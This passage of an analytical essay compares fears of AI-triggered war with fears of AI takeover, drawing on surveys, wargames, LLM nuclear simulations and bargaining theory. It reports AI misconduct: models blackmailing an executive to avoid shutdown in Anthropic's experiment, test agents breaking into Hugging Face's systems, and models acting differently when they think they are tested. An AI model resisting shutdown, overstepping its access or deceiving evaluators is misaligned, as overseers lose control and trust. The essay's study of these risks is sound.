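| We can always just turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |

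Field concludes that experts hold one of two broad views, "AI as a controllable tool" or "AI as an uncontrollable agent". Experts who thought AI would have no goals of its own also tended to think that people could switch it off and that others exaggerated the risks. They generally wanted more advanced AI sooner. Experts who expected AI to develop a drive to preserve itself tended to think that technical researchers should worry about catastrophe.

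However, these are correlations between answers, and Field included some as weak as 0.25. At that strength, many people will agree with one statement in a group and disagree with another. The survey shows that the beliefs within each of the two groups often go together, but it doesn't show that experts divide into two camps.

The group averages, however, suggest that many experts who aren't especially worried about catastrophe already accept that AI may have something like its own aims, but doubt that people would be unable to stop it. Safety researchers differed only slightly from everyone else on whether AI would develop a drive for self-preservation and control (3.71 against about 3.35). They differed far more on whether people could always turn off a badly behaved system (1.29 against nearly 3). The superforecasters who assessed Carlsmith's premises also disagreed with him most about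 whether people would be unable to stop such an AI.

Only about ten safety researchers took part, 9.3% of the sample. It looks as though only seven of them rated the statements, because all nine of their average ratings are multiples of one-seventh, to within rounding. Most came from the fellowship programme that also paid for the survey. Replacing one or two of them could have changed the averages noticeably, although probably not enough to close the gap on switching AI off.

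Field suggests that much scepticism comes from not knowing the safety literature. In the sample, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the term. Among participants who were at least fairly familiar with the term "scalable oversight" (keeping control of AI as it becomes more capable than people), 15% agreed that we can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest.

That could mean that reading the literature makes people worry, or that worried people are more likely to read it. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was also weak, at −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in the answers. Field tried to change people's minds by giving each participant one of four short readings at random. One was a summary of the alignment problem by Stuart Russell, who co-wrote a standard AI textbook, and another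 was a news article that didn't mention catastrophe. None of the readings had a clear effect. A few pages may be too little to teach anyone a subject, but the result doesn't support the theory that sceptics only need to hear the arguments.

Field did not set out to survey security analysts, so the results can't show how they would answer. But one respondent made the analysts' case fairly well. When asked for the biggest misconception about catastrophic risk from AI, this person said it was the idea that the risk comes from rogue AI rather than from slow harm to society. The example they gave was autonomous weapons leading to more military confrontation.

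### Would AI systems and humanity go to war?

Most theories of war deal with states, but their reasoning doesn't always depend on the parties being human. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Goldstein applies one of these theories to a conflict between people and misaligned AI systems. He wants to connect research on war with research on AI safety.

He uses the bargaining theory of war, which the political scientist James Fearon set out in 1995. War destroys things that both sides value, so both should prefer to divide what they dispute without fighting. The theory tries to explain why they sometimes go to war anyway.

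Suppose AI systems and humanity dispute resources worth 100. The AI systems have a 40% chance of winning a war, the winner would take everything, and each side would lose 10 by fighting. War is then worth 30 to the AI systems (40 minus 10) and 50 to humanity (60 minus 10). Any agreement that gives the AI systems between 30 and 50 is better for both sides than fighting. The width of this range equals the two sides' combined losses from fighting, so an acceptable agreement always exists if both sides know the odds and can trust each other.

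Goldstein thinks AI systems and humans would often lack both the knowledge and the trust needed for a deal. Suppose they are dividing something worth 100, and a war would do 10 worth of damage to each side. If the AI systems believe they have a 60% chance of winning, they will demand at least 50. If humanity puts the AI systems' chance at 30%, it will offer no more than 40. They will fight even though both would prefer a deal, because the 30-point gap between their estimates is larger than the war's total damage of 20. Goldstein expects such gaps to be large because AI capabilities are difficult to measure, nobody has ever fought this kind of war, and the two sides might draw different conclusions from the same information.

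Trust is a problem because AI systems keep improving. Suppose their chance of winning a war against humanity will rise from 40% to 80% within a year. Whatever the two sides agree today, the AI systems could then reopen the deal and demand at least 70 of the 100 at stake. That would leave humanity with 30 at most, while fighting now is worth 50 to it. Unless the AI systems can guarantee that they won't use their future strength, humanity has a reason to attack first. Singer's preventive war between states follows the same logic.

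A war with AI systems might also be harder to limit. Human enemies can agree to spare each other's cities or keep the fighting within certain borders because each has something similar to lose. AI systems may have no civilians, cities or territory, so we could offer little in return for a promise to spare ours.

Goldstein argues that AI systems would not necessarily need a government to fight a war, since most wars today are civil wars. He says they could learn to cooperate in stages, starting with something like a strike and moving on to mutual protection. He also says his analysis could apply to one very capable system, a group of different ones, or a swarm of identical agents.

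He limits the argument to AI with roughly human-level power, because a much stronger system would have no more reason to bargain with us than a person has to bargain with an anthill. Geist and Lohn set superintelligence aside for a similar reason when they studied nuclear stability. Bargaining theory is therefore useful only for one period of AI development, which could be short if systems improve quickly. But that period would also be dangerous, because rapid improvement would make people want to strike before it was too late.

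Alignment researchers would probably welcome some of Goldstein's remedies, such as measuring AI capabilities more carefully and capping their growth, but they might find others alarming. He suggests that people could give AI systems territory, citizenship or a democratic state of their own so that the systems have something to lose. If the systems were misaligned, these measures would also give them a secure base.

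When an AI system's goals are wrong, alignment researchers mostly want to correct them or avoid building the system. Goldstein instead wants institutions that would give AI systems a reason to cooperate whatever their goals turn out to be, which is how governments have usually dealt with rivals they couldn't change. Under a lasting settlement of that kind, people would share control of the future with AI systems. This wouldn't be a takeover, because the AI systems would hold only part of the power.

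### Whom would officials blame?

If an AI system attacked, governments would first have to work out that it had. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four exercises, beginning in spring 2025, in which RAND tested how people might respond. The team included Michael Vermeer, who led RAND's study of extinction.

In each two-hour exercise, between 11 and 14 participants played senior members of the US National Security Council. They learned that a huge cyberattack had struck vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. Similar attacks were happening around the world, and nobody knew who was responsible. The players discussed what to tell the president. The organisers then moved the scenario forward a week and revealed that uncontrolled AI agents, whose motives were unknown, had carried out the attack, were spreading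 through the world's computers, and had begun to take over factories.

The players' advice depended heavily on whom they suspected:

- If China was responsible, they considered the attack an act of war. They wanted a forceful response that would also discourage China from moving against Taiwan.
- If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad international coalition, preferably with China in it.
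- If it was a rogue AI, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks before the AI could spread further.

A government can't easily mobilise against China in the Taiwan Strait while urgently asking it for help. So the players looked for steps that would make sense whoever was to blame, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised and better protecting critical infrastructure.

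The exercises don't show whether officials would recognise an attack by AI, because the organisers told the players that AI was responsible. They are also only a partial guide to how officials think, because only 17 of the 50 participants were current or former government officials. The rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere, and only the fourth group consisted entirely of officials. Smith and colleagues summarise the discussions without saying how many players favoured each explanation.

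Even so, their results show how a belief about agency could affect the danger of war. An official who is sure that AI is always somebody's tool would respond to an attack like this one by looking for the government behind it, and China would be an obvious suspect. If the United States then retaliated, and the AI had not been trying to provoke a war, the result would be an AI-triggered war that began with a mistake about who had acted. But if governments readily accepted that AI systems sometimes attack on their own, a state could launch an attack and blame it on a runaway program.

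RAND has also run exercises in which AI is a tool, so the same institution can evidently plan for both possibilities. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten sessions with 119 participants about people misusing AI to create new viruses.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. This was a much smaller version of the kind of event RAND's players had discussed. They had expected the government to depend on private companies for information about an AI's behaviour. A slow answer from those companies would be far more dangerous if the power had gone out during a crisis over Taiwan.

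From a security point of view, the break-in looks like an accident. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a RAND paper from the same month, Jackson (2026) warns that damaging AI incidents may become persistent. He counts accidents, misuse and contagion among the harms that countries will have to manage. In those terms, a company tested something dangerous and failed to contain it, as a laboratory might let a virus escape, and the obvious remedy is better containment.

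An alignment researcher would be more interested in why the agents did it. If they attacked Hugging Face because it would help them with their test, that would be instrumental convergence on a small scale, since access to another company's computers was useful for a goal that had nothing to do with that company. Better containment would still help, but the next group of agents might have the same reason to look for a way out. If they mistook Hugging Face for one of their assigned targets, the break-in would reveal much less about their goals.

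These descriptions are compatible, and the Federation of American Scientists' amended formula allows for both. Weak isolation was the vulnerability, and it also helped create the threat. The agents were also actors in the limited sense that matters for a risk assessment. A security analyst would normally start by asking what OpenAI wanted, but nobody could have predicted the attack that way.

The incident is much weaker evidence about takeover. The agents were being tested on hacking, so breaking into computers was the kind of work they had been given, even though Hugging Face was the wrong target. Breaking into one company is also far less than gaining lasting control over humanity's future. And the break-in can't settle whether people could still switch off a more capable system that resisted shutdown, the question on which Field's safety researchers differed sharply from their colleagues.

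## What does each side accept as evidence?

Security analysts mostly argue from past wars, false alarms and wargames. Alignment researchers rely more on trends in AI capabilities, experiments on existing models, and reasoning about what a system with goals would do. So an analyst and a researcher can agree about everything that happened in the Hugging Face break-in and still disagree about whether it is evidence for a future takeover.

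Singer argues from history throughout his AI Frontiers commentary. He says that imaginary bomber and missile gaps contributed to the Cuban Missile Crisis, and that the Bush administration and Saddam Hussein both made claims about Iraqi weapons that did not exist. These cases are good evidence that governments misjudge each other's weapons, but weaker evidence that misjudging AI would start a great-power war, since the Cuban crisis ended peacefully and Iraq was not a great power.

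False alarms are also ambiguous evidence. In the Soviet false alarm of 1983, the warning system failed, but the officer on duty caught the mistake. An analyst who focuses on the system will think the world was lucky, while one who focuses on the officer will think the safeguards worked. Wargames let researchers run a crisis many times, but the players know that nobody will die, and the organisers decide what can happen.

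According to the Federation of American Scientists, people who expect AI to become an autonomous power point to its rapid progress, especially in writing software, which could let AI do more of the research that produces new AI. They also rely on philosophical arguments such as instrumental convergence. Progress is easy to measure but hard to interpret. In the Federation's example, a model's good score on the entrance test for American law schools doesn't show that it could practise law. A model may also solve a difficult problem once and then fail at a very similar one. Rising test scores therefore give much stronger support to Carlsmith's first premise, that people will be able to build very capable systems, than to his later premises about losing control of them.

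### Counting the years without a disaster

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised a way to estimate the chance of an event from a record alone. If something has not happened in n years, his rule puts the chance that it happens at least once in the next m years at

m / (n + m + 1)

The rule assumes that the risk is the same every year and that, before looking at the record, we consider every yearly risk from 0% to 100% equally likely. After n years without the event, the chance of another year without it is (n + 1)/(n + 2). If that year also passes without it, the chance for the following year is (n + 2)/(n + 3), and so on. Multiplying the fractions for the next m years cancels most of the terms and leaves (n + 1)/(n + m + 1), the chance that the event doesn't happen in those years. Subtracting this from 1 gives the formula.

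Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, a span of 81 years. Laplace's rule of succession therefore gives a 50/132 chance, or about 38%, of nuclear use in the next 50 years. If we start counting years without an AI takeover in 2023, just after the release of ChatGPT, the span is only 3 years, and the same rule gives a 50/54 chance, or about 93%, of a takeover in the next 50 years.

The second figure, 93%, is not a useful estimate. With no record at all, the rule gives 50/51, or 98%, so three years of observation have lowered the answer by only five percentage points. Nearly all of the 93% comes from the initial assumption that a yearly risk of 90% is as likely as one of 1%. The rule would give the same figure for any other event that hasn't happened since 2023, however unlikely. The systems of 2023 were also not capable of taking over, so the absence of a takeover is almost no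 evidence about what much more capable systems would do.

The answer for takeover also depends heavily on when we start counting and what we count:

| Event | Years without it | Laplace's chance in the next 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| AI takeover, from 2023 | 3 | 93% |
| AI takeover, from 1956, when AI became a research field | 70 | 41% |
| Takeover by anything non-human, from the first *Homo sapiens* | about 300,000 | 0.02% |
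| Nuclear use in war, from 1945 | 81 | 38% |
| Nuclear use in war, from the first Soviet test in 1949 | 77 | 39% |
| AI-triggered war, from 2023 | 3 | 93% |

The nuclear figure is much less sensitive to the starting date, but it is still shaky. If we include the attacks of 1945, giving one year with nuclear use and 81 without, the figure rises to 61%. If we instead use another standard starting assumption, which gives more weight to very low and very high yearly risks, it falls to 21%. The yearly risk has also surely changed, since the number of nuclear-armed states has grown from one to nine and some years were far more dangerous than others.

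*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026, King's College London) raises another problem, survivorship bias. Every great-power crisis we can study ended without nuclear use, so the norm against using nuclear weapons may be more fragile than it looks, because it may never have faced enough pressure to break it.

The 38% also covers any use of a nuclear weapon, even a single small one, for any reason, so it is not an estimate of great-power war, let alone one triggered by AI. The last row of the table shows that AI-triggered war has the same short record as takeover, so the rule produces the same absurd 93% for both.

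### Which past cases are relevant?

Security analysts treat an AI-triggered war as a kind of great-power war, which gives them a much longer record to work from. Great-power wars are their reference class, the set of past cases used to estimate how likely a new case is. This choice is reasonable because states would still fight an AI-triggered war with weapons that already exist. But some of these analysts also argue that AI is transforming deterrence. If they are right, the record from before AI is a weaker guide to the future, and they can't rely on it fully.

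Takeover has no similarly obvious reference class. According to the Federation of American Scientists, people who think AI is mostly hype compare it with cryptocurrency, while those who think it is a normal technology compare it with steam and electricity. People who expect AI to become an autonomous power prefer to compare it with biological evolution, pandemics or an unfamiliar intelligence.

How likely AI takeover seems depends largely on what AI is compared to. Comparing it to a steam engine makes takeover seem unlikely, since no steam engine has ever tried to take over, but humans have driven many less intelligent species to extinction, so comparing AI to a rival species makes takeover seem more likely. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) mentions a study in which people concerned about AI found precedents like these extinctions persuasive, while sceptics thought that sweeping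 changes tend to be slow. Choosing between the two comparisons requires knowing whether advanced AI will be more like a machine or a rival species, which is most of what the two groups disagree about.

### Language models in a simulated nuclear crisis

Payne's study drew a lot of press attention when it came out in February 2026 because it combined a nuclear wargame with an experiment on AI. Three language models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Over 21 games, each pair of models met six times and each model played once against a copy of itself.

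On each turn, both models assessed the situation and predicted what the other would do. Each then announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announced intention. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war and were described in words rather than numbers. To represent accidents, the rules sometimes replaced a model's choice with a more extreme one, and the opponent couldn't tell that this had happened.

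In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield rather than for destroying cities. Singer's summary, that the models "reached for the nuclear trigger 95% of the time", is easy to misread as a share of decisions. Games lasted nearly 16 turns on average, so the two players made about 31 decisions per game. If each decision independently had a 9% chance of being a nuclear strike, about 95% of games would contain at least one. The real decisions were not independent, but the example shows how a fairly uncommon choice can occur in almost every game.

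All-out nuclear war was much rarer. It happened three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once, and the other two were accidents that the rules imposed after GPT-5.2 had chosen something less extreme. But no model chose any of the eight actions that involved a concession, even when it was losing.

GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in only 17% of games without a deadline, but in every game with one. Someone who had tested it only without deadlines would have concluded that it was cautious. The games with deadlines also had different stories, and Payne can't fully separate the two effects.

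The rules may explain some of the aggression. Each turn, the side that escalated further gained territory, and gaining enough territory won the game. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 lost every time it played another model, largely because it held back. No people played the game, so we don't know how often people would have used nuclear weapons under these rules. Payne does cite earlier research in which language models were more aggressive than national-security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China.

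*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, August 2026) reports a much larger test, in which models gave advice instead of taking part in a contest. The team, from CSIS and the company Scale AI, gave eight models 151 nuclear policy scenarios, varied the real countries in them, and collected about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the models recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8% to 23% of answers, depending on the model. No model recommended actual use in more than 1.9% of its answers to these scenarios.

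These figures can't be compared directly with Payne's 95%, because a single answer gives a model far fewer chances to use nuclear weapons than a long game. They do suggest that the 95% depends heavily on the format. The inconsistency of the advice may be more worrying, because a president who asked twice might get two different recommendations. Jensen and colleagues asked each question five times, changing only the order of the options, and all five answers agreed for just 43% of the escalation questions.

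### Would any government hand over the decision?

Singer expects leaders to keep the launch decision, so he objects that studies like Payne's test a situation that will not arise. He adds that only 3% of Americans think people should trust information from AI "almost all of the time", so a leader who proposed trusting it with nuclear war could expect to lose office. Authoritarian leaders are even less likely to give up the decision. In China, the decision belongs solely to the chairman of the Central Military Commission, who also leads the Communist Party.

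Payne agrees that nobody is proposing to let language models make nuclear decisions, but he says armed forces already use AI for intelligence analysis and decision support, and will probably use it more for choosing targets, judging how a conflict might escalate and communicating in a crisis. It therefore matters how these systems reason, and whether a system that seems restrained in one situation will be restrained in another. He also thinks simulations can help researchers study how crises develop, as long as the researchers learn where the models reason like people and where they don't.

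This is a fair answer, but if people still make the decision, the danger depends on how an AI's advice affects them, which neither Payne nor Jensen and his colleagues measured. A slightly biased adviser that leaders trust could do more harm than a reckless one they ignore. Lohn similarly points out that we can't learn from the 95% figure how real crises will develop, how closely today's world of several powers resembles a contest between two, or how far leaders would defer to AI.

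### A model that resorts to blackmail

Alignment researchers also cite striking percentages. In June 2025, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published an experiment on what it called agentic misalignment. Its researchers assigned 16 models from several developers to jobs at fictional companies. In the best-known version, the model managed a company's email and had an ordinary business goal. It then found messages revealing that an executive was about to shut it down and was having an affair.

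Although nobody asked the models to do anything harmful, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash tried to blackmail an executive in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. Some other models tried this far less often. The result resembles instrumental convergence.

The main objection is that the setting was contrived. The researchers put a threat and a secret into the same small inbox and left the model with few other ways to avoid shutdown. A model that has learned from many stories might have continued this one in the obvious way. The researchers acknowledged the setting was artificial and said they knew of no such behaviour in real use.

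They also had Claude Opus 4 consider whether it was in a test. It used blackmail in 55% of the runs where it said the situation was real, but in only 6.5% of those where it said it was being tested. That counts against the idea that it was only playing along with an obvious fiction. This evidence isn't conclusive, because what a model writes about its situation may not determine its behaviour.

*2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, an announcement carried by the Australian news agency AAP, describes how models can change their behaviour depending on the context, which makes safety tests harder to trust. An alignment researcher can discount good behaviour in a test by saying that the model recognised the test, and a sceptic can discount bad behaviour by saying that the test was unrealistic. Either may be right, but someone who gives the same reply every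 time is no longer learning from the tests.

The blackmail experiment and Payne's games are good evidence that these models can behave dangerously under some conditions, but neither shows how often those conditions will occur. A security analyst who cites the 95% from Payne's games as a warning can't dismiss the 96% from the blackmail experiment just because the company was fictional, since the nuclear powers in the games were fictional too.

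### The evidence dilemma

Both groups may have to give advice before better evidence is available. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma" in the International AI Safety Report 2026. AI capabilities change quickly, but evidence about their effects on society takes time to collect and assess. A government that acts too early may adopt rules that are weak or aimed at the wrong problem, but if it waits too long, the harm may be hard to reverse.

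The Federation of American Scientists adds that AI's uneven performance makes the dilemma worse. A jump in test scores may not lead to reliable performance in practice, and a failed product doesn't show that progress has stopped. The Federation recommends asking what evidence would count for or against a danger, and whether that evidence is likely to arrive in time.

Some evidence about the risk of AI-triggered war will probably arrive before a major war does. Armed forces will use AI in smaller conflicts first, and governments can study false alarms and crises that end peacefully. Whether evidence about takeover arrives in time depends on how misaligned systems behave while they are weak. Developers will have plenty of warning if these systems fail in obvious ways. But if they behave well until they are powerful enough to take over, as Carlsmith fears some might, the clearest evidence will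 come too late to use.

So the dilemma is probably worse for takeover, but only if that kind of patient deception is a real possibility, which is part of the dispute. Governments also can't use the dilemma to decide which danger to act on, because almost any new danger could become serious before the evidence is in, and they can't treat all of them as urgent.

### Separating evidence from ignorance

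Andrew Lohn, who co-wrote RAND's 2018 study of AI and nuclear war, thinks some of the confusion comes from expressing everything as a probability. He asks how likely we are to roll a star on a die when we have seen only three of its sides, one with a star and two blank.

He gives three answers. One of the three sides we have seen has a star, so we might estimate a probability of 1/3. But we know of only one star among six sides, so the evidence that a star will come up supports only 1/6, which he calls Belief. Up to four sides could have stars, so the Plausibility, which is how much the evidence doesn't rule out, is 4/6. The gap between Belief and Plausibility measures our ignorance. If we had seen all six sides, all three numbers would be the same.

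Lohn proposes that experts describe a danger with three numbers that add up to 1: how certain they are that it will happen, how certain they are that it won't, and how much they don't know. To get a probability, he divides the first number by the sum of the first two. An expert who gives a 25% chance of catastrophe might therefore mean 0.25, 0.75 and 0, which implies full knowledge of the risk, or 0.001, 0.003 and 0.996, which implies almost total ignorance. A policymaker who hears only "25%" can't tell how much the expert knows.

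In an earlier study, a group of sceptics put the probability of an AI catastrophe at 0.1%, and a second group put it at 25%. Lohn shows that both groups could have had the same Belief in catastrophe, 0.0005, if the sceptics had a lot of evidence against it and the second group had very little. The groups would then disagree only about the evidence against catastrophe. But nobody asked them the extra question needed to check this.

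The same method could explain how people rank war and takeover differently even if they give both the same probability. The numbers here are invented:

| | Evidence for | Evidence against | Ignorance | Probability | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-triggered war | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 17% | 50% |
| AI takeover | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.94 | 17% | 95% |

Security analysts seem closer to ranking dangers by the evidence for them, which would put war first, while alignment researchers seem closer to ranking them by what nobody can rule out, which would put takeover first.

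Neither approach is enough by itself. If we consider only the evidence for a danger, we will tend to ignore new dangers. But almost any unstudied danger is highly plausible in Lohn's sense, so a high Plausibility may reflect only a lack of research.

Lohn acknowledges other weaknesses. Different ways of combining experts' views can give very different results. In his example, two experts are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe. If the rest of each expert's view is ignorance, their combined Belief is 32%. If the rest is certainty that no catastrophe will happen, it is about 3% or 4%, depending on the formula. He also acknowledges that experts may be worse at estimating these quantities than probabilities, because they have had less practice.

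He advises policymakers that when an expert gives a probability, they should also ask how strong the evidence is that the catastrophe will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't.

### Does each side meet its own standard?

AI-triggered war has no precedent, so it also fails the test of a security analyst who wants a precedent before taking takeover seriously. The specific case that AI makes war more likely depends on expert workshops, an unpublished model of missile hunting, simulations and historical analogies. Nuclear strategy also began with a lot of abstract reasoning. Payne notes that two of its founders, Herman Kahn and Thomas Schelling, made progress without data from real nuclear crises. Schelling worked out how a government could make a threat believable, much as Carlsmith works out what an AI system would do to achieve a flawed goal.

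Strategists were reasoning about people, whose fears and ambitions they already understood fairly well, and they could later compare their theories with what governments did. Alignment researchers, however, are trying to predict how systems that don't exist yet will behave, so their experiments on current models help only if future systems resemble those models in the ways that matter.

Alignment researchers can be inconsistent too. If they think ten years of good behaviour by an AI would prove little, they should be equally cautious about treating 81 years without nuclear war as evidence of safety. Those who set aside nuclear winter because nobody has tested the models should explain why equally untested reasoning about AI deserves more trust.

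According to Lohn, the concerned group in that earlier study was more willing than the sceptics to rely on theoretical arguments with many steps. Sceptics often doubt the case for takeover because it has many steps, but so do most routes to an AI-triggered war. The route through vulnerable missiles, for example, requires AI that can find the missiles, or a government that fears it can, and then a crisis, a first strike and retaliation. Anyone who multiplies the probabilities of Carlsmith's six premises to get a low probability of takeover should do the same with the steps to war.

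The evidence for war is still stronger in one respect. We know that nuclear weapons work, that great powers fight and that leaders misread each other, so only the amount of risk that AI adds is in doubt. In the argument for takeover, nearly everything after the first premise is in doubt. Security analysts would be right to worry about war even if AI had no effect on the risk. But the evidence for the risk that AI adds is not clearly better than the evidence for takeover.

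## How do training and employers shape what each side fears and advises?

The evidence on both dangers leaves a lot of room for judgement, and people's training and jobs probably affect the judgements they make. Anyone can look up what a profession studies, whom it advises and who pays for its work, but it is much harder to show that any of this made a particular person fear war or takeover.

### What each profession looks for

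Security analysts learn to ask what rival governments want and what holds them back. Karl Mueller of RAND does this in his paper for the collection by Kreps and colleagues on the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI). He argues that the race can cause a war only if it gives leaders a new motive to attack, such as insecurity or overconfidence, and deterrence then fails to stop them. He describes three kinds of remedy: defences that make an attack less likely to succeed, threats of retaliation, and reassurance that makes peace more attractive. All three work by changing a leader's decision, so none would correct an AI system that had learned the wrong goal.

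Alignment researchers learn to ask what a training process rewards, and whether a system will behave in new situations as it did in training. Miles Brundage, who worked on policy at OpenAI until 2024, reasons this way in the same collection. He notes that AI systems sometimes write code that doesn't solve the problem but that they expect people to accept as a solution. He adds that building systems that know what people want is getting easier, but making them care about it is harder. In this account, things can go wrong even if every government involved has good intentions.

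The two professions also have different clients. Security analysts mainly advise governments, which must deal with existing rivals and weapons. Alignment researchers advise AI developers as well as governments, often about systems that nobody has built yet. The security scholars in the collection generally expected AGI later than Brundage did, so working on unbuilt systems doesn't necessarily mean worrying about a more distant future.

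### Four answers to a question about conflict

RAND and Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, published the collection in September 2025. The editors had asked how the AGI race might affect international security and stability, and the authors mostly took "stability" to mean the absence of conflict between states. The table covers four of the five papers. The fifth, by Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, is about arms control.

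| Author | When AGI might arrive | Main worry | Treatment of loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarah Kreps | In 15 to 30 years | A long period in which nobody knows what rivals' AI can do | Discusses AGI's errors but not goals of its own |
| Miles Brundage | By the end of 2027, for work done on a computer | Companies and states cut corners on safety | One of four kinds of crisis he describes |
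| James Fearon | His argument doesn't depend on the date | Terrorists gain powerful weapons, and propaganda destroys trust | Has no "considered views" |
| Karl Mueller | Not before the 2030s | One state attacks another's AI programme | Sets aside wars that AI starts by itself |

Fearon's remark concerns a list of five security problems that Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of RAND drew up. One is that AI systems could act on their own and threaten global security. Fearon gives his opinion on the other four problems. Mueller mentions only in a footnote that AI might take control of military forces and start wars, and he calls this unlikely and avoidable "at least in the near term". Brundage, the only one of the four writers with a background in the AI industry, discusses loss of control at length.

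Kreps, Fearon and Mueller give detailed advice about war and terrorism and almost none about loss of control, but this doesn't show that they think takeover is unlikely. Fearon declined to judge it, Mueller's footnote covers only the near term, and the editors had asked about international security. Mitre and Predd, who are also security analysts, include AI agency on their list. Still, a minister who read only Kreps, Fearon and Mueller might easily conclude that they consider the risk of takeover low.

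### Where one sits

Zweibelson, writing from inside the military, says people's views on AI depend on their institutional position. He sorts people into three "AI tribes", a label he admits is provocative. "Boomers" think progress will stall and AI will remain a tool. "Doomers" expect a catastrophe. "Groomers" think nobody can stop AGI but that careful preparation could make it enormously beneficial.

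Zweibelson's best evidence for this comes from his own profession. Until recently, he writes, strategists and foreign-policy experts could laugh at people who warned about advanced AI. Most military theorists also assume that new weapons change the character of war but never its nature. An officer taught this will tend to see AI as one more invention, like the tank or the missile. Zweibelson thinks the assumption may stop holding if AI starts to understand war in ways its designers can't follow.

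The tribes do not match the two sides of the dispute over war and takeover, however. Zweibelson's doomers include both people who fear that an authoritarian government will win the AGI race and people who fear that AGI will enslave or destroy humanity. In *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI*, Amadori, Behrens and colleagues separate these fears into a dominance doctrine and an extinction doctrine. Supporters of both expect AI to become overwhelmingly powerful soon, but they disagree about whether its makers could control it. Amadori and his colleagues also have a position in this dispute, since they work for ControlAI and Conjecture, organisations that are worried about losing control of AI.

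Zweibelson wants the "Free World" to win the race and avert the dangers any winner would still face. His opening scenario shows how hard doing both could be. In 2030, an American AGI persuades leaders that only it can protect the country from China's AGI, and takes control of all US defences. Within 12 hours, the Chinese system judges this a threat and responds. The two systems destroy each other and nearly all advanced technology, which doesn't directly harm people but returns humanity to the seventeenth century. This would be neither an AI-triggered war, since AI takes the decisive actions, nor a takeover, since neither system survives.

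### Who pays, and what follows from it

RAND's AGI initiative funds its work from operating income and gifts. Its donors include Open Philanthropy, which employed Carlsmith in 2021, and Jaan Tallinn, an investor who co-founded the Future of Life Institute and Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. So some of the same donors support both alignment research and the work of security scholars.

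RAND says its donors have no influence over its findings. Fearon's argument in the collection that the race doesn't justify panic gives some support to this. Donors may still influence which questions researchers ask. Without donors willing to pay for work on AGI, RAND might have asked Fearon and Mueller about something else, though that is conjecture.

Claims about motives are also mostly conjecture. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) accuses AI companies and safety organisations of using an arms race with China and speculative existential risks to justify lower safety standards for military AI. Mueller says companies and individuals have strong incentives to exaggerate what AGI could do, because this attracts investment. One could equally say that defence analysts benefit when governments fear China. But incentives often conflict. An AI company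 that persuades people its product might kill them could attract investors but also prompt regulation.

An employer's written policies are better evidence of its influence than guesses about motives. Brundage points out that in 2025 the safety policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all said the company might relax its safeguards if other companies did. Safety researchers at those companies therefore worked under policies that depended partly on what competitors did.

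Even a proven bias would not show that a belief is false. If a fire inspector takes money from a sprinkler company and then says a building has dangerous wiring, the payment is a good reason to check the wiring, but the wiring may still be dangerous.

Where a belief comes from matters more when we treat the number of experts who hold it as evidence. Suppose 1,000 students read the argument for fearing AI takeover, 50 find it convincing, and only those 50 become alignment researchers. A survey of the field would find that everyone accepts the argument, although 95% of the people who read it did not. Similarly, if a defence ministry attracted only people who already feared war, a survey of its staff would find that they all fear it. Neither result would show whether the people who joined were right.

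Training also can't explain everything. Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun pioneered the same kind of machine learning and shared the Turing Award, but in a list of estimates that Amadori and colleagues reproduce, Hinton puts the chance of extinction from uncontrolled AI at 50% and LeCun puts it at 0%.

### Accepting some risk of nuclear war

We can learn more about how people rank dangers from what they would give up to reduce the one they put first. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, published by TIME in March 2023, Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI alignment, called for an end to all large AI training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armed forces. In passages quoted by Futurism, he wrote that countries should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike" and should fear a violation of the ban more than a war between nations. He wanted nuclear-armed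 countries to accept "some risk of nuclear exchange" if necessary to prevent large training runs.

In the text that appeared in TIME, he argues that people normally learn from failure, but nobody would be left to learn from this one, whereas the survivors of a nuclear war could still try to do better. He also thinks the danger is extremely likely, and Amadori and colleagues list his estimate as above 95%.

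The trade depends heavily on that estimate. Suppose a ban would halve whatever risk of takeover a person believes in, but add 10 percentage points to the risk of nuclear war:

- At 95%, it removes 47.5 points of takeover risk, so the ban is worth it even if a takeover is only a quarter as bad as the war.
- At 5%, Carlsmith's original estimate, it removes 2.5 points, so a takeover has to be more than four times as bad.
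- At 1%, it removes half a point, so a takeover has to be more than twenty times as bad.

Two people could therefore agree completely about how terrible each outcome would be and still disagree about the airstrike.

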